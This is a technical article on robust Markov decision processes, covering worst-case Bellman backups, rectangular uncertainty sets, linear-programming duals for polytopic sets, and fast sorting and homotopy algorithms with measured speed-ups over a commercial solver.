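# Robust value iteration with polytopic and ellipsoidal transition uncertainty

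## Robust Markov decision processes and the worst-case backup

A Markov decision process models a sequence of decisions with random outcomes. At each step, an agent observes the state of a system, picks an action and collects a reward. The system then moves to a new state with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action. Researchers use the model in operations research, artificial intelligence and the formal verification of software. Suilen, Badings and colleagues (2024) point out in their survey *Robust Markov Decision Processes* that the model assumes exact knowledge of the transition probabilities, which is often unavailable in practice.

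A robust Markov decision process replaces each transition distribution with a set of distributions, and the goal is to find the policy with the best worst-case value over those sets. Robust value iteration computes this policy by repeating the robust backup, which updates the value of every state. Each backup involves solving a small minimisation problem for every state and action, and the shape of the sets determines the type of problem. A polytope, which is a bounded set with flat faces, leads to a linear program. An ellipsoid, which is a stretched ball, leads to a second-order cone program when its points must also be probability distributions.

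### The model with known probabilities

A finite, discounted Markov decision process has a finite set $S$ of states and a finite set $A$ of actions. Taking action $a$ in state $s$ earns a reward $r(s,a)$, and the next state follows a distribution $p_{s,a}$. This distribution is a vector in the probability simplex $\Delta$, the set of all vectors with one entry per state whose entries are non-negative and sum to one. A reward $t$ steps ahead is multiplied by $\gamma^t$, where $\gamma \in [0,1)$ is the discount factor.

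A policy $\pi$ assigns an action to each state. Its value function gives, for each starting state, the expected discounted reward that the policy collects:

$$v^{\pi}(s)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}\,r(s_t,a_t)\;\Big|\;s_0=s\Big].$$

Splitting off the first reward gives $v^{\pi}(s)=r(s,\pi(s))+\gamma\,p_{s,\pi(s)}^{\top}v^{\pi}$, the reward now plus the discounted average of what follows. To search for the best policy, replace the prescribed action by the best available one. The result is the ordinary Bellman backup, which turns a guess $v$ at the optimal values into a closer guess $Bv$:

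$$(Bv)(s)=\max_{a\in A}\big[\,r(s,a)+\gamma\,p_{s,a}^{\top}v\,\big].$$

Exactly one vector satisfies $v=Bv$. It is the value function of an optimal policy, and choosing an action that attains the maximum in each state gives such a policy. Value iteration finds the vector by applying the backup repeatedly. One backup takes on the order of $|S|^2|A|$ arithmetic operations, since each state-action pair needs one inner product of length $|S|$ (Grand-Clément, 2026, lecture notes *Robust Markov Decision Processes*).

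### What estimation errors do

In most applications, $p_{s,a}$ is estimated from counts of past transitions, so it has sampling error. Iyengar (2002) observed in the technical report *Robust dynamic programming* that practitioners commonly ignored this error and optimised as though the estimate were exact, even though the resulting policy can be quite sensitive to it.

Consider a machine that earns 1 in each period while it works. After each period it is still working with probability $q$, and once broken it earns nothing. Its owner can also sell it for 40 while it works. With $\gamma=0.99$, running it until it breaks is worth $1/(1-0.99q)$. Suppose the records of identical machines cover 100 working periods and show one failure, so the estimate is $q=0.99$. Running the machine then seems worth about 50.3, and the owner keeps it. If $q$ is actually 0.97, two percentage points lower, running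 it is worth only about 25.2, which is half the estimated value and about 15 less than the sale price. Such an error is not unusual, because with $q=0.97$ a record of 100 periods shows at most one failure about one time in five.

Errors in the transition probabilities compound because the same probabilities are applied at every step. In matrix form, the value of a policy is $v^{\pi}=(I-\gamma P_{\pi})^{-1}r_{\pi}$, where row $s$ of $P_\pi$ is the distribution $p_{s,\pi(s)}$ and $r_\pi$ lists the rewards. The inverse can magnify small changes in $P_\pi$, and this effect grows as $\gamma$ approaches 1. Maximising over actions adds further bias because it favours actions whose estimates happen to be too high.

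### Uncertainty sets and the max-min objective

The robust approach keeps the estimate $\hat p_{s,a}$, now called the nominal distribution, but also considers other distributions around it. Together they form an uncertainty set, which contains every transition distribution to guard against. For example, letting each entry differ from its estimate by at most some $\epsilon$ gives a set with flat faces, while bounding the Euclidean distance from $\hat p_{s,a}$ gives a round one.

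Write $P$ for a complete collection of transition distributions, one for each state and action, and $\mathcal P$ for the set of collections that the uncertainty permits. The robust problem is

$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{P\in\mathcal P}\;\mathbb{E}^{\pi,P}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}\,r(s_t,a_t)\Big].$$

A robust Markov decision process can be seen as a game in which the agent commits to a policy and then an imaginary opponent, called nature, picks the transition probabilities that are worst for that policy. If $q$ can be anywhere between 0.97 and 0.99, the worst-case value of running the machine is 25.2, so an owner guarding against the worst case sells it for 40. If $q$ turns out to be 0.99, the owner has given up about 10 in exchange for that protection.

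The designer can use statistics to choose the size of the uncertainty set. Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem (2010), in a paper also entitled *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, use an observation history to construct a confidence region that contains the unknown parameters with a chosen probability $1-\beta$, then look for the policy with the best worst-case return over that region. Whenever the region contains the true parameters, the policy's actual return is at least its worst-case return, so this bound holds with probability at least $1-\beta$. A Bayesian would instead average over the possible transition matrices, but Nilim and El Ghaoui argue in *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices* that this is difficult to apply because it requires a complete prior distribution over those matrices.

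For an arbitrary set $\mathcal P$, though, the max-min problem is intractable. Even finding the worst case of one fixed policy is NP-hard in general, including when $\mathcal P$ is convex. Grand-Clément presents a proof that follows Joel Goh and coauthors. Take a directed graph with $n$ nodes and treat each node as a state with a single action. Nature may choose any transition matrix that moves only along the graph's edges and whose rows and columns each sum to one. The starting node has a reward of 1 and the other nodes have a reward of 0, so nature minimizes the discounted reward by delaying returns to the start. The column condition keeps the average return time at or below $n$ steps, so the discounted reward is at least $1/(1-\gamma^{n})$. Nature attains this bound exactly when the graph contains a Hamiltonian cycle, a tour that visits every node once and returns to its start. Deciding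 whether a graph has such a cycle is NP-hard.

The uncertainty set in this proof is a polytope, so the problem can be hard even under polytopic uncertainty. The difficulty comes from the column condition, which couples the transitions out of each state to those out of all the others.

### Rectangularity moves the minimum inside

An uncertainty set is (s,a)-rectangular when it is a product of separate sets, one for each state and action:

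$$\mathcal P=\prod_{(s,a)\in S\times A}\mathcal P(s,a),\qquad \mathcal P(s,a)\subseteq\Delta .$$

Under (s,a)-rectangularity, nature chooses a distribution for each state-action pair independently. Suilen and colleagues give an example with two actions in one state, one action in another, and an unknown probability for each of the three state-action pairs. If each probability can take any value from 0.1 to 0.9 regardless of the others, the set is (s,a)-rectangular. The set is no longer (s,a)-rectangular if, in the state with two actions, the second action's probability must be twice the first's. Nature can still choose independently for each state, a weaker property called s-rectangularity.

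For (s,a)-rectangular sets the worst-case counterpart of the Bellman backup is

$$(Tv)(s)=\max_{a\in A}\Big[\,r(s,a)+\gamma\min_{p\in\mathcal P(s,a)}p^{\top}v\,\Big].$$

This is the robust backup. The max-min problem has a single minimum over collections of distributions, whereas the backup has many minima, one inside each bracket. The argument that the two agree starts from the fact that repeated robust backups converge to a vector $v^{*}$ with $v^{*}=Tv^{*}$. The sets $\mathcal P(s,a)$ should be closed, so that nature has a worst choice to make. Suppose that in every state $s$ the agent takes an action $a$ that attains the maximum for $v^{*}$. Then $r(s,a)+\gamma\,p^{\top}v^{*}\ge v^{*}(s)$ for every distribution $p$ that nature can pick from $\mathcal P(s,a)$. Applying this inequality at each step shows that the agent collects at least $v^{*}(s)$ from every starting state $s$.

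Nature can also prevent the agent from earning more than $v^{*}$. For each state and action, let $p^{*}_{s,a}$ be a distribution in $\mathcal P(s,a)$ that minimises $p^{\top}v^{*}$. If nature plays all of these together, the agent faces an ordinary Markov decision process whose Bellman backup leaves $v^{*}$ unchanged. So $v^{*}$ is the optimal value of that process, and no policy, even a history-dependent one, earns more in it. The upper and lower bounds therefore meet at $v^{*}$. The argument uses rectangularity once, to ensure that nature may choose the separate minimisers $p^{*}_{s,a}$ together.

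The same argument shows that the agent needs neither randomness nor memory. It also settles a question of interpretation. Nature might fix the probabilities once and for all, which is the natural reading of an estimation error, or pick them afresh at every step. Iyengar warned that an opponent whose present choice never limits its later ones is not always a fair model, especially over an infinite horizon. But Nilim and El Ghaoui show that in the discounted infinite-horizon problem both readings give the same optimal value, and that with a finite horizon the gap shrinks geometrically as the horizon grows. (They minimise costs against a maximising nature; reversing the signs gives the version here.)

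All of this can fail when the uncertainty links the actions. In one of Grand-Clément's examples, the agent moves from a base state to either a good state, which pays 1, or a bad state, which pays 0, and then returns to the base. One action reaches the good state with probability $p$ and the other with probability $1-p$, and the agent knows only that $p$ is either 0 or 1. With $\gamma=0.9$, choosing the action by a fair coin toss at every visit to the base guarantees about 2.37, the most that any memoryless policy can guarantee. Tossing the coin only at the first visit, then repeating the action if it reached the good state and switching if it didn't, guarantees about 4.29. The robust backup lets nature set the two actions' transitions separately, so nature sends both to the bad state and the computed value is 0, which is a valid lower bound but a useless one.

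The condition is nearly necessary. Grand-Clément proves that, for a closed set $\mathcal P$, the robust backup gives the correct optimum for all rewards, discount factors and starting distributions exactly when the convex hull of $\mathcal P$ is (s,a)-rectangular. These rewards include ones that depend on the next state, which the robust backup can handle because nature then averages $r(s,a,\cdot)+\gamma v$ instead of $\gamma v$, and the average is still linear in $p$. For narrower families of rewards, the backup also gives the correct optimum for some other sets.

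In 1973, Satia and Lave studied processes with polytopic uncertainty sets that were independent for each state and action. The modern theory builds on two papers from 2005. Iyengar (2005) attached a set of distributions to each state and action and identified rectangularity, a notion from the economics of ambiguous beliefs, as the property that extends the results of ordinary dynamic programming to the robust case. Nilim and El Ghaoui (2005) were motivated by the same concern about estimated probabilities in *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, and the term "inner problem" for the minimisation inside the backup comes from their work.

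### The inner problem

One robust backup solves $|S||A|$ inner problems, each of the form

$$\min_{p\in\mathcal P(s,a)}p^{\top}v .$$

During a backup $v$ is a fixed vector, so the objective is linear for any uncertainty set, and any difficulty must come from the set. In their shorter paper, Nilim and El Ghaoui argued against polytopes because general ones add considerable computation, and because polytopes, especially interval bounds, may describe statistical error so poorly that the resulting policy is far too cautious. These are separate concerns, since a set may be good in one respect and bad in the other. They preferred sets that bound the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution lies from another. For these sets, a simple bisection solves the inner problem in time roughly proportional to the number of states.

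For polytopes and ellipsoids, the inner problem belongs to one of two standard classes. A linear program (LP) minimises a linear function $c^{\top}x$ subject to finitely many linear equations and inequalities. Its feasible set has flat faces, and if the set is bounded and nonempty, at least one corner attains the minimum.

A second-order cone program (SOCP) also minimises a linear function, but besides linear constraints it allows constraints of the form $\|Fx+g\|_2\le h^{\top}x+k$, which bound the Euclidean length of an affine expression. Setting $F$ and $g$ to zero makes this constraint linear, so every LP is an SOCP. When $F$ is nonzero, the constraint can give the feasible set a curved boundary, and the minimum need not be at a corner.

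A single state and action are enough to compare the two. Let the action have three possible successors, with nominal distribution $\hat p=(0.5,\,0.3,\,0.2)$ and next-state values $v=(10,\,5,\,0)$. The nominal expectation is

$$\hat p^{\top}v=0.5\cdot 10+0.3\cdot 5+0.2\cdot 0=6.5 .$$

Nature lowers this figure fastest by shifting probability from the first successor to the third, which takes off 1 for every 0.1 shifted. If $\mathcal P(s,a)$ contains only $\hat p$, nature can shift nothing and the inner minimum stays at 6.5. If $\mathcal P(s,a)$ is the whole simplex, nature puts all the probability on the third successor and the minimum is 0. Any other set that contains $\hat p$ gives a minimum between 0 and 6.5, and two sets of similar size can give different minimums because one has corners where the other is round. Does the shape of $\mathcal P(s,a)$ affect only this minimum, or also the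 work of computing it, the number of backups that value iteration needs, and whether an exact solution is possible?

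## Polytopic uncertainty and the inner linear program

A polytope has two descriptions. One lists the linear inequalities that its points satisfy. A polytopic uncertainty set then has the form

$$\mathcal P(s,a)=\{p\in\Delta:\;Bp\le c\}.$$

Here $\Delta$ is the probability simplex, and the rows of $Bp\le c$ are the constraints the designer places on the distribution $p$. The other description defines the set as all weighted averages $\sum_k\lambda_k p^{(k)}$ of its vertices $p^{(1)},\dots,p^{(K)}$, with non-negative weights $\lambda_k$ that sum to one.

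Take the running example, with $\hat p=(0.5,\,0.3,\,0.2)$ and $v=(10,\,5,\,0)$, and let each probability differ from its estimate by at most 0.1. The inequalities are $0.4\le p_1\le 0.6$, $0.2\le p_2\le 0.4$ and $0.1\le p_3\le 0.3$. In the plane of vectors that sum to one, they enclose a hexagon. At each of its six vertices, 0.1 of probability has moved from one successor to another:

| Vertex | Expected next-state value |
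|---|---|
| (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) | 5.5 |
| (0.4, 0.4, 0.2) | 6.0 |
| (0.5, 0.2, 0.3) | 6.0 |
| (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) | 7.0 |
| (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) | 7.0 |
| (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) | 7.5 |

No other point of the hexagon goes below 5.5. Any point $p$ of a polytope is an average of its vertices, so

$$p^{\top}v=\sum_k\lambda_k\,\big(p^{(k)}\big)^{\top}v ,$$

and an average can't be smaller than its smallest term. The argument uses nothing about this particular set or this particular $v$. In every polytope, for every value vector, some vertex is a worst case. Other points can tie with it, but only when they are averages of vertices that tie among themselves. Nature therefore loses nothing by restricting itself to finitely many distributions for each state and action.

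### The linear program and its dual

For a fixed $v$, the inner problem over a polytope is the linear program

$$\min_{p}\;v^{\top}p\quad\text{subject to}\quad Bp\le c,\;\;\mathbf 1^{\top}p=1,\;\;p\ge 0 .$$

Every linear program has a dual, a second linear program that searches for the best provable bound on the first. To derive it here, attach a multiplier $\mu_j\ge 0$ to each row of $Bp\le c$ and a multiplier $\nu$ of either sign to the equation $\mathbf 1^{\top}p=1$. For any feasible $p$, the product $\mu^{\top}(Bp-c)$ is at most zero and $\nu(1-\mathbf 1^{\top}p)$ is exactly zero. Adding both to the objective can only lower it:

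$$v^{\top}p\;\ge\;v^{\top}p+\mu^{\top}(Bp-c)+\nu(1-\mathbf 1^{\top}p)\;=\;\nu-c^{\top}\mu+(v+B^{\top}\mu-\nu\mathbf 1)^{\top}p .$$

Suppose the multipliers make every entry of $v+B^{\top}\mu-\nu\mathbf 1$ non-negative. Since $p\ge 0$, the last term is then non-negative too, and $\nu-c^{\top}\mu$ is a lower bound on $v^{\top}p$ that no longer mentions $p$. The dual looks for the largest such bound:

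$$\max_{\mu\ge 0,\;\nu}\;\nu-c^{\top}\mu\quad\text{subject to}\quad \nu\le v_i+(B^{\top}\mu)_i\;\text{ for every successor } i .$$

The feasible set is bounded and non-empty, so the strong duality theorem of linear programming applies and the two optimal values coincide. The best $\nu$ for a given $\mu$ is the smallest of its upper limits, which leaves

$$\min_{p\in\mathcal P(s,a)}p^{\top}v\;=\;\max_{\mu\ge 0}\Big[\min_i\big(v_i+(B^{\top}\mu)_i\big)-c^{\top}\mu\Big].$$

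In the example, the worst vertex $(0.4,0.3,0.3)$ meets two limits with equality, $p_1\ge 0.4$ and $p_3\le 0.3$. We give each of these a multiplier of 5, give the other limits zero, and set $\nu=5$. The three dual constraints are then $5\le 10-5$, $5\le 5$ and $5\le 0+5$, which all hold, and the dual bound is $5-0.3\cdot 5+0.4\cdot 5=5.5$. No feasible distribution can give a value below this bound, and the vertex attains it, so 5.5 is the minimum of the inner problem.

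Each multiplier also gives the rate at which the worst case changes with its constraint's limit. Raising the limit on $p_3$ from 0.3 to 0.31 lowers the worst case by $5\cdot 0.01$, to 5.45, because nature moves the extra 0.01 from the second successor to the third. Any multipliers that satisfy the dual constraints give a lower bound on the worst case, even if they aren't optimal, so a solver that stops early with feasible multipliers underestimates it. Stopping early with a feasible $p$ overestimates it, which is the unsafe direction for the agent.

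Some sets need auxiliary variables $u$ in addition to the probabilities, with constraints of the form $Bp+Gu\le c$. The derivation is the same except that $u$ may have either sign, so the bound holds only if $G^{\top}\mu=0$, which is added to the dual as a constraint. *Linear Programming Representations and Strongly Polynomial Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Zhong and Ye, 2026) uses this lifted form throughout and also includes the reward in the constraints, so an action's reward can depend on which distribution nature picks. The value vector appears only in the dual's constraints, and linearly, so *On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics* (Suilen and Pérez, 2026) can combine the duals of all states into a single linear program that evaluates a whole policy.

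### From familiar sets to linear constraints

Designers usually choose a type of set that suits their data, then derive $B$ and $c$ from it.

Intervals are the simplest kind of polytopic uncertainty, since $\ell_i\le p_i\le h_i$ is already linear. The set is non-empty when the lower limits sum to at most one and the upper limits to at least one. *Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs* (Schnitzer, Abate and Parker, 2026) describes the standard way to obtain the limits before introducing its own polytopes over parameters shared by several transitions. The learner treats the number of observed moves from a state to a successor as a binomial count, computes a confidence interval for each transition probability, and divides the permitted error probability $\delta$ equally among all transitions. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every true probability then lies in its interval. Dividing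 $\delta$ means that each transition needs more observations. By the normal approximation, estimating a single probability near one half to within 0.1 takes about 100 observations at 95 per cent confidence. If 1,000 transitions share the same 5 per cent of error, each needs about 410.

An $L_1$ ball limits the total change instead, $\sum_i|p_i-\hat p_i|\le\epsilon$. The absolute values aren't linear, and Suilen and Pérez give two ways to remove them. One keeps the $n=|S|$ variables and writes an inequality $t^{\top}(p-\hat p)\le\epsilon$ for every vector $t$ of plus and minus ones, of which there are $2^{n}$. The other adds one auxiliary variable per successor:

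$$-u\le p-\hat p\le u,\qquad \mathbf 1^{\top}u\le\epsilon .$$

The constraints force $u_i\ge|p_i-\hat p_i|$, so the sum of the $u_i$ is at least the $L_1$ distance. Every point of the ball remains feasible because we can choose $u_i=|p_i-\hat p_i|$. With 20 successors, the first version needs 1,048,576 inequalities and the second needs 41, not counting the conditions that make $p$ a distribution.

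Each unit of probability that nature moves counts twice in the $L_1$ distance, once where it leaves and once where it arrives. A ball of radius 0.2 around $\hat p=(0.5,0.3,0.2)$ therefore lets nature move 0.1, which it does best by moving it from the first successor to the third. The minimum is 5.5 at $(0.4,0.3,0.3)$, the same as with intervals of ±0.1, because the two sets are the same hexagon. When three changes sum to zero, the other two together cancel the one largest in magnitude, so the $L_1$ distance is always twice the size of the largest change.

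With four successors, the $L_1$ ball and the intervals can give different minima. For example, $\hat p=(0.3,0.3,0.2,0.2)$ and $v=(10,8,2,0)$ give a nominal expectation of 5.8. The $L_1$ ball of radius 0.2 still allows only 0.1 of probability to move in total, and moving it from the first successor to the last gives the minimum of 4.8. The intervals of ±0.1 also allow 0.1 to move from the second successor to the third at the same time, which lowers the minimum to 4.2. Intervals don't limit how many probabilities can be wrong at once, so with many successors they are much more pessimistic than an $L_1$ ball of the same width.

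A weighted $L_1$ ball limits changes to some probabilities more tightly than changes to others. The only change to the lifted constraints is to replace $\mathbf 1^{\top}u\le\epsilon$ with $w^{\top}u\le\rho$, where $w_i$ is the weight of successor $i$ and $\rho$ is the budget. *Partial Policy Iteration for L1-Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Ho, Petrik and Wiesemann, 2021) uses weights proportional to the distance of each successor's value from the average value, which improves the statistical guarantee for the robust policy.

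None of these sets takes account of how similar two successors are. A Wasserstein ball does. It charges nature for each unit of probability according to how far the unit travels, given a cost $C_{ij}$ for moving it from successor $i$ to successor $j$. The auxiliary variables form a transport plan, an $n\times n$ table $\Pi\ge 0$ whose entry $\Pi_{ij}$ is the amount moved from $i$ to $j$:

$$\Pi\mathbf 1=\hat p,\qquad \Pi^{\top}\mathbf 1=p,\qquad \sum_{i,j}C_{ij}\Pi_{ij}\le\rho .$$

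The row sums require the probability mass to start from the nominal distribution, and the column sums require it to end at $p$. Place the three successors of the example on a line, one unit apart, with cost equal to distance and a budget of 0.2. Moving a unit of mass one unit of distance can lower the value by 5, so the minimum is again $6.5-0.2\cdot 5=5.5$. This time many distributions attain it, among them $(0.4,0.3,0.3)$, $(0.3,0.5,0.2)$ and $(0.5,0.1,0.4)$.

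Zhong and Ye prove that a weighted $L_1$ ball is a transport set. If moving a unit of probability from $i$ to $j$ costs $w_i+w_j$ and leaving it in place costs nothing, the minimum transport cost from $\hat p$ to $p$ equals the weighted $L_1$ distance between them. The Wasserstein form has $n^{2}$ auxiliary variables, while the $L_1$ form has $n$.

### Solving the same program many times

A problem with 1,000 states and 10 actions has 10,000 inner problems per backup, so 200 backups require solving two million. The obvious method is to solve each one with a general-purpose solver. This works for any polytope, but Ho and colleagues put the worst case for the $L_1$ program at about $n^{4.5}$ operations, compared with $n$ for the inner product in an ordinary backup.

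However, the constraints for a given state and action stay the same between backups, and only the objective $v$ changes. The simplex method suits this well because it moves from vertex to neighbouring vertex for as long as the objective improves. The vertex where it stopped in the last backup is still feasible in the next one, so it can start there instead of from scratch, which is called a warm start. If the old vertex is still optimal, the method only has to confirm it.

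How much can $v$ change before the worst vertex does? Let $p^{*}$ be the worst vertex for $v$, and let $q$ be another vertex whose expectation is higher by a gap $g$. If no entry of $v$ changes by more than $d$, the gap shrinks by at most $d\,\|q-p^{*}\|_1$, so $p^{*}$ still beats $q$ as long as

$$d<\frac{g}{\|q-p^{*}\|_1}.$$

In the hexagon, the two vertices closest to $(0.4,0.3,0.3)$ each have a gap of 0.5 and lie at an $L_1$ distance of 0.2. Every entry of $v$ can therefore change by up to 2.5 without changing the optimal vertex. The value vectors in value iteration converge, so their changes eventually fall below any such threshold. From then on, if the final worst vertex is unique, each solve only confirms it. When an early backup does change the optimal vertex, the correction is often small. For example, if $v$ becomes $(9,0,1)$, the second successor becomes the worst, and the new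 optimum $(0.4,0.4,0.2)$ is next to the old one on the hexagon.

Warm starts do not improve the worst case, because under the common pivoting rules the simplex method takes exponentially many steps on some linear programs. They also require storing a vertex for every state-action pair. Still, they are probably the sensible default for a polytope with no special structure.

Another way to exploit the fixed constraints is to list all the vertices once, before the first backup. Each inner problem then becomes $K$ inner products and a comparison. Whether this is practical depends on $K$, which varies greatly among the sets above. Suppose $\hat p$ is far enough from the edge of the simplex that no probability can reach zero. The $L_1$ ball of radius $\epsilon$ then has only $n(n-1)$ vertices, each obtained from $\hat p$ by moving probability $\epsilon/2$ from one successor to another. If $n$ is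 even and all intervals have the same width, each vertex of the interval set has half of the successors at their upper limits and half at their lower limits. The interval set therefore has 252 vertices for 10 successors, 184,756 for 20 and about 155 million for 30.

The interval set needs only $2n$ inequalities, while the $L_1$ ball without auxiliary variables needs exponentially many, essentially one for each event whose total probability it bounds. A short list of vertices does not imply a short list of inequalities, or the reverse, so complexity results have to state which description they assume.

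### Sorting the successors

For intervals, a five-line algorithm solves the inner problem without a solver or a list of vertices. It gives every successor its minimum probability, then assigns the remaining probability to the worst successors first. Ho and colleagues credit this method to Givan, Leach and Dean, who published it in 2000, as do Zhong and Ye.

1. Sort the successors by value, lowest first, as $i_1,i_2,\dots,i_n$.
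2. Set $p_i=\ell_i$ for every $i$, and set the remainder $m=1-\sum_i\ell_i$.
3. For $k=1,\dots,n$, compute $\delta=\min(h_{i_k}-\ell_{i_k},\,m)$.
4. Add $\delta$ to $p_{i_k}$, subtract $\delta$ from $m$, and return to line 3 for the next $k$.
5. Return $p$ and $p^{\top}v$.

In the example, line 1 orders the successors third, second, first. Line 2 sets $p=(0.4,0.2,0.1)$, which leaves a remainder of 0.3. On the first pass, line 3 allows an increase of 0.2 in the third successor's probability, and line 4 raises it to 0.3 and cuts the remainder to 0.1. On the second pass, the second successor's probability could also increase by 0.2, but only 0.1 is left, so it rises from 0.2 to 0.3. The last pass leaves the first successor's probability unchanged. Line 5 returns $(0.4,0.3,0.3)$ and 5.5.

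To prove that this is always optimal, let $F_k(p)=p_{i_1}+\dots+p_{i_k}$ be the total probability of the $k$ worst successors. Rearranging the sum gives

$$p^{\top}v=v_{i_n}-\sum_{k=1}^{n-1}\big(v_{i_{k+1}}-v_{i_k}\big)F_k(p).$$

The differences in brackets are non-negative, so the value is lowest when every $F_k$ is as large as possible. $F_k$ can't exceed the sum of the upper limits of the $k$ worst successors, or one minus the sum of the lower limits of the others. The algorithm reaches the smaller of these two caps for every $k$ at once, so no feasible distribution gives a lower value. In the example, $F_1=0.3$ and $F_2=0.6$, and the formula gives $10-5\cdot0.3-5\cdot0.6=5.5$.

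The same argument applies to an $L_1$ ball, with the single cap $F_k\le\min(1,\;F_k(\hat p)+\epsilon/2)$. The algorithm raises the probability of the worst successor by $\epsilon/2$, or to one if that comes first. It takes the same amount from the others, starting with the highest-value successor and moving to the next highest when that successor's probability reaches zero.

In both cases the worst-case distribution depends only on the order of the values. Zhong and Ye call such sets order compatible. Every state and action in a backup faces the same $v$, so a single sort, taking on the order of $n\log n$ steps, is enough for all of them. Each inner problem then takes on the order of $n$ further operations, and the whole robust backup takes on the order of $n^{2}|A|$, the same as the ordinary backup with known probabilities. Nilim and El Ghaoui's objection that polytopes add considerable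 computation is therefore right about general polytopes but doesn't apply to these two. One extra constraint can make it apply again. If the designer also knows, say, that $p_1\ge 2p_2$, the caps on the different $F_k$ may no longer be reachable together, and the inner problem is once more an ordinary linear program.

An $L_\infty$ ball, which bounds the largest change in any entry, is a set of intervals of equal width, so the algorithm applies to it. Zhong and Ye extend this to a weighted version, where entry $i$ can change by at most $\delta/w_i$ in either direction and must stay between 0 and 1. Behzadian, Petrik and Ho developed a method for $L_\infty$ sets that traces the minimum as a function of the radius, which matters when the actions of one state have to share a budget.

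### Tracing the worst case as the ball grows

With weights in the $L_1$ norm, sorting the successors by value is no longer enough to find the worst-case distribution, because raising the probability of the worst successor may use more of the radius $\xi$ than raising that of a slightly better one by the same amount. *Fast Bellman Updates for Robust MDPs* (Ho, Petrik and Wiesemann, 2018) solves this case with a homotopy method, which starts at $\xi=0$, where the set contains only $\hat p$, and tracks the solution as $\xi$ grows. The minimum falls as a convex, piecewise linear function of $\xi$, and on each linear piece only two probabilities change, as probability moves from a donor to a receiver.

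Moving a unit of probability from donor $i$ to receiver $j$ lowers the expectation by $v_i-v_j$. If the donor is at or below its nominal probability and the receiver at or above, the move uses $w_i+w_j$ of the radius, so the expectation falls at the rate

$$\frac{v_i-v_j}{w_i+w_j}$$

per unit of radius. There is a second kind of move. A successor that received probability earlier may be above its nominal value, and taking some of it back refunds radius instead of using it. If $w_j>w_i$, the rate is then $(v_i-v_j)/(w_j-w_i)$. The algorithm computes the rates of all moves of both kinds, sorts them from fastest to slowest, and works down the list. It skips any move whose donor has nothing to give. Otherwise it carries on until the donor reaches zero or, in a move of the second kind, its nominal probability. It stops when it has used up the radius.

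One of the examples in the 2018 paper has four successors with values $(2.9,\,0.9,\,1.5,\,0)$, nominal distribution $(0.2,\,0.3,\,0.3,\,0.2)$ and weights $(1,\,1,\,2,\,2)$. Working through it gives the following path:

| Radius | Worst distribution | Expectation | Move that led here | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.2, 0.3, 0.3, 0.2) | 1.30 | | |
| 0.4 | (0, 0.5, 0.3, 0.2) | 0.90 | 1 to 2 | 1.0 |
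| 0.6 | (0, 0.3, 0.3, 0.4) | 0.72 | 2 back to nominal, into 4 | 0.9 |
| 1.8 | (0, 0.3, 0, 0.7) | 0.27 | 3 to 4 | 0.375 |
| 2.7 | (0, 0, 0, 1) | 0 | 2 to 4 | 0.3 |

Nature first adds probability to successor 2, even though successor 4 has the lowest value, because raising successor 2's probability uses half as much of the budget. It benefits from moving this added probability to successor 4 only once successor 1 has none left. Without weights, the successor with the lowest value always receives all the moved probability from the start.

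There are about $n^{2}$ pairs, so sorting all the moves takes on the order of $n^{2}\log n$ steps. In their trials, Ho and colleagues found this plain version no faster than a commercial solver, and sometimes slower. The remedy is to discard any receiver for which another successor has a lower value and no larger weight, since that successor is always the better receiver. When the weights take only $C$ different values, at most $C$ receivers remain, and the running time falls to order $Cn\log(Cn)$. For the unweighted ball this is $n\log n$, the same as earlier algorithms by Iyengar and by Petrik and Subramanian. But if all the weights differ, many receivers may remain, and the worst case is still quadratic.

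Zhong and Ye removed that last obstacle in 2026 by working with the dual of the transport form. Its only multiplier is a price $\lambda$ on the budget:

$$\max_{\lambda\ge 0}\;\sum_i\hat p_i\,\min_j\big(v_j+\lambda C_{ij}\big)-\lambda\rho .$$

For a given multiplier $\lambda$, each unit of probability at $i$ goes wherever value plus transport cost is lowest. For a weighted $L_1$ ball, this minimum is the smaller of $v_i$, for staying at $i$, and $\lambda w_i+E(\lambda)$, for leaving, where $E(\lambda)=\min_j(v_j+\lambda w_j)$. The function $E$ doesn't depend on $i$. It is the lower envelope of $n$ lines and can be built in $O(n\log n)$ time by sorting them by slope. In the example, $E(\lambda)$ is $2\lambda$ for $\lambda$ up to 0.9, from successor 4, and $0.9+\lambda$ above that, from successor 2. These are the only two successors that receive probability in the table, and their lines cross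 at the rate at which successor 2 passes the probability it gained to successor 4.

A Wasserstein ball has no such common function, since each starting point has its own row of costs, but the dual is still a search over a single number. The running times, in orders of magnitude, are as follows:

| Set | Auxiliary variables in the LP | Preparation for a new $v$ | Then, per state and action |
|---|---|---|---|
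| Intervals | none | $n\log n$ | $n$ |
| $L_1$ ball | $n$ | $n\log n$ | $n$ |
| Weighted $L_1$ ball | $n$ | $n\log n$ for each weight vector | $n$ |
| Wasserstein ball | $n^{2}$ | $n^{2}\log n$ for each cost matrix | $n\log n$ |

These methods return the exact minimum and a distribution that attains it, and their operation counts don't depend on a tolerance. They need the same number of backups as any other exact solver, so they change only the time per backup.

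### Measured speed-ups over a solver

In 2018, Ho and colleagues compared the time the homotopy method and Gurobi 7.5, a commercial optimisation package, took to solve a single inner problem. They used randomly generated problems and an inventory problem, with 50 to 400 states, and averaged over nine radii from 0 to 2 and five runs. The homotopy method was about 1,000 times faster for the plain $L_1$ norm and about 100 times faster with weights. The gap grew considerably with problem size only when the actions of a state shared one budget, although the abstract reports this growth without that restriction. For (s,a)-rectangular sets, the ratio barely changed between 50 and 400 states.

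Three years later they timed 200 complete backups against Gurobi 9.0, with all processor threads in use and a discount factor of 0.995. In the inventory problem, a retailer decides how much to order, and the problem has many actions and many possible successors for each. In the cart-pole problem, a controller balances a pole on a moving cart by pushing it left or right, so there are two actions, and each has few successors. Nature could move probability only to successors with a positive nominal probability. The times for (s,a)-rectangular sets, in seconds, were:

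| Problem | States | Norm | Gurobi | Homotopy | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory | 100 | plain | 13.96 | 0.02 | about 700 |
| Inventory | 100 | weighted | 13.85 | 0.75 | 18 |
| Inventory | 500 | plain | 583.20 | 0.36 | 1,620 |
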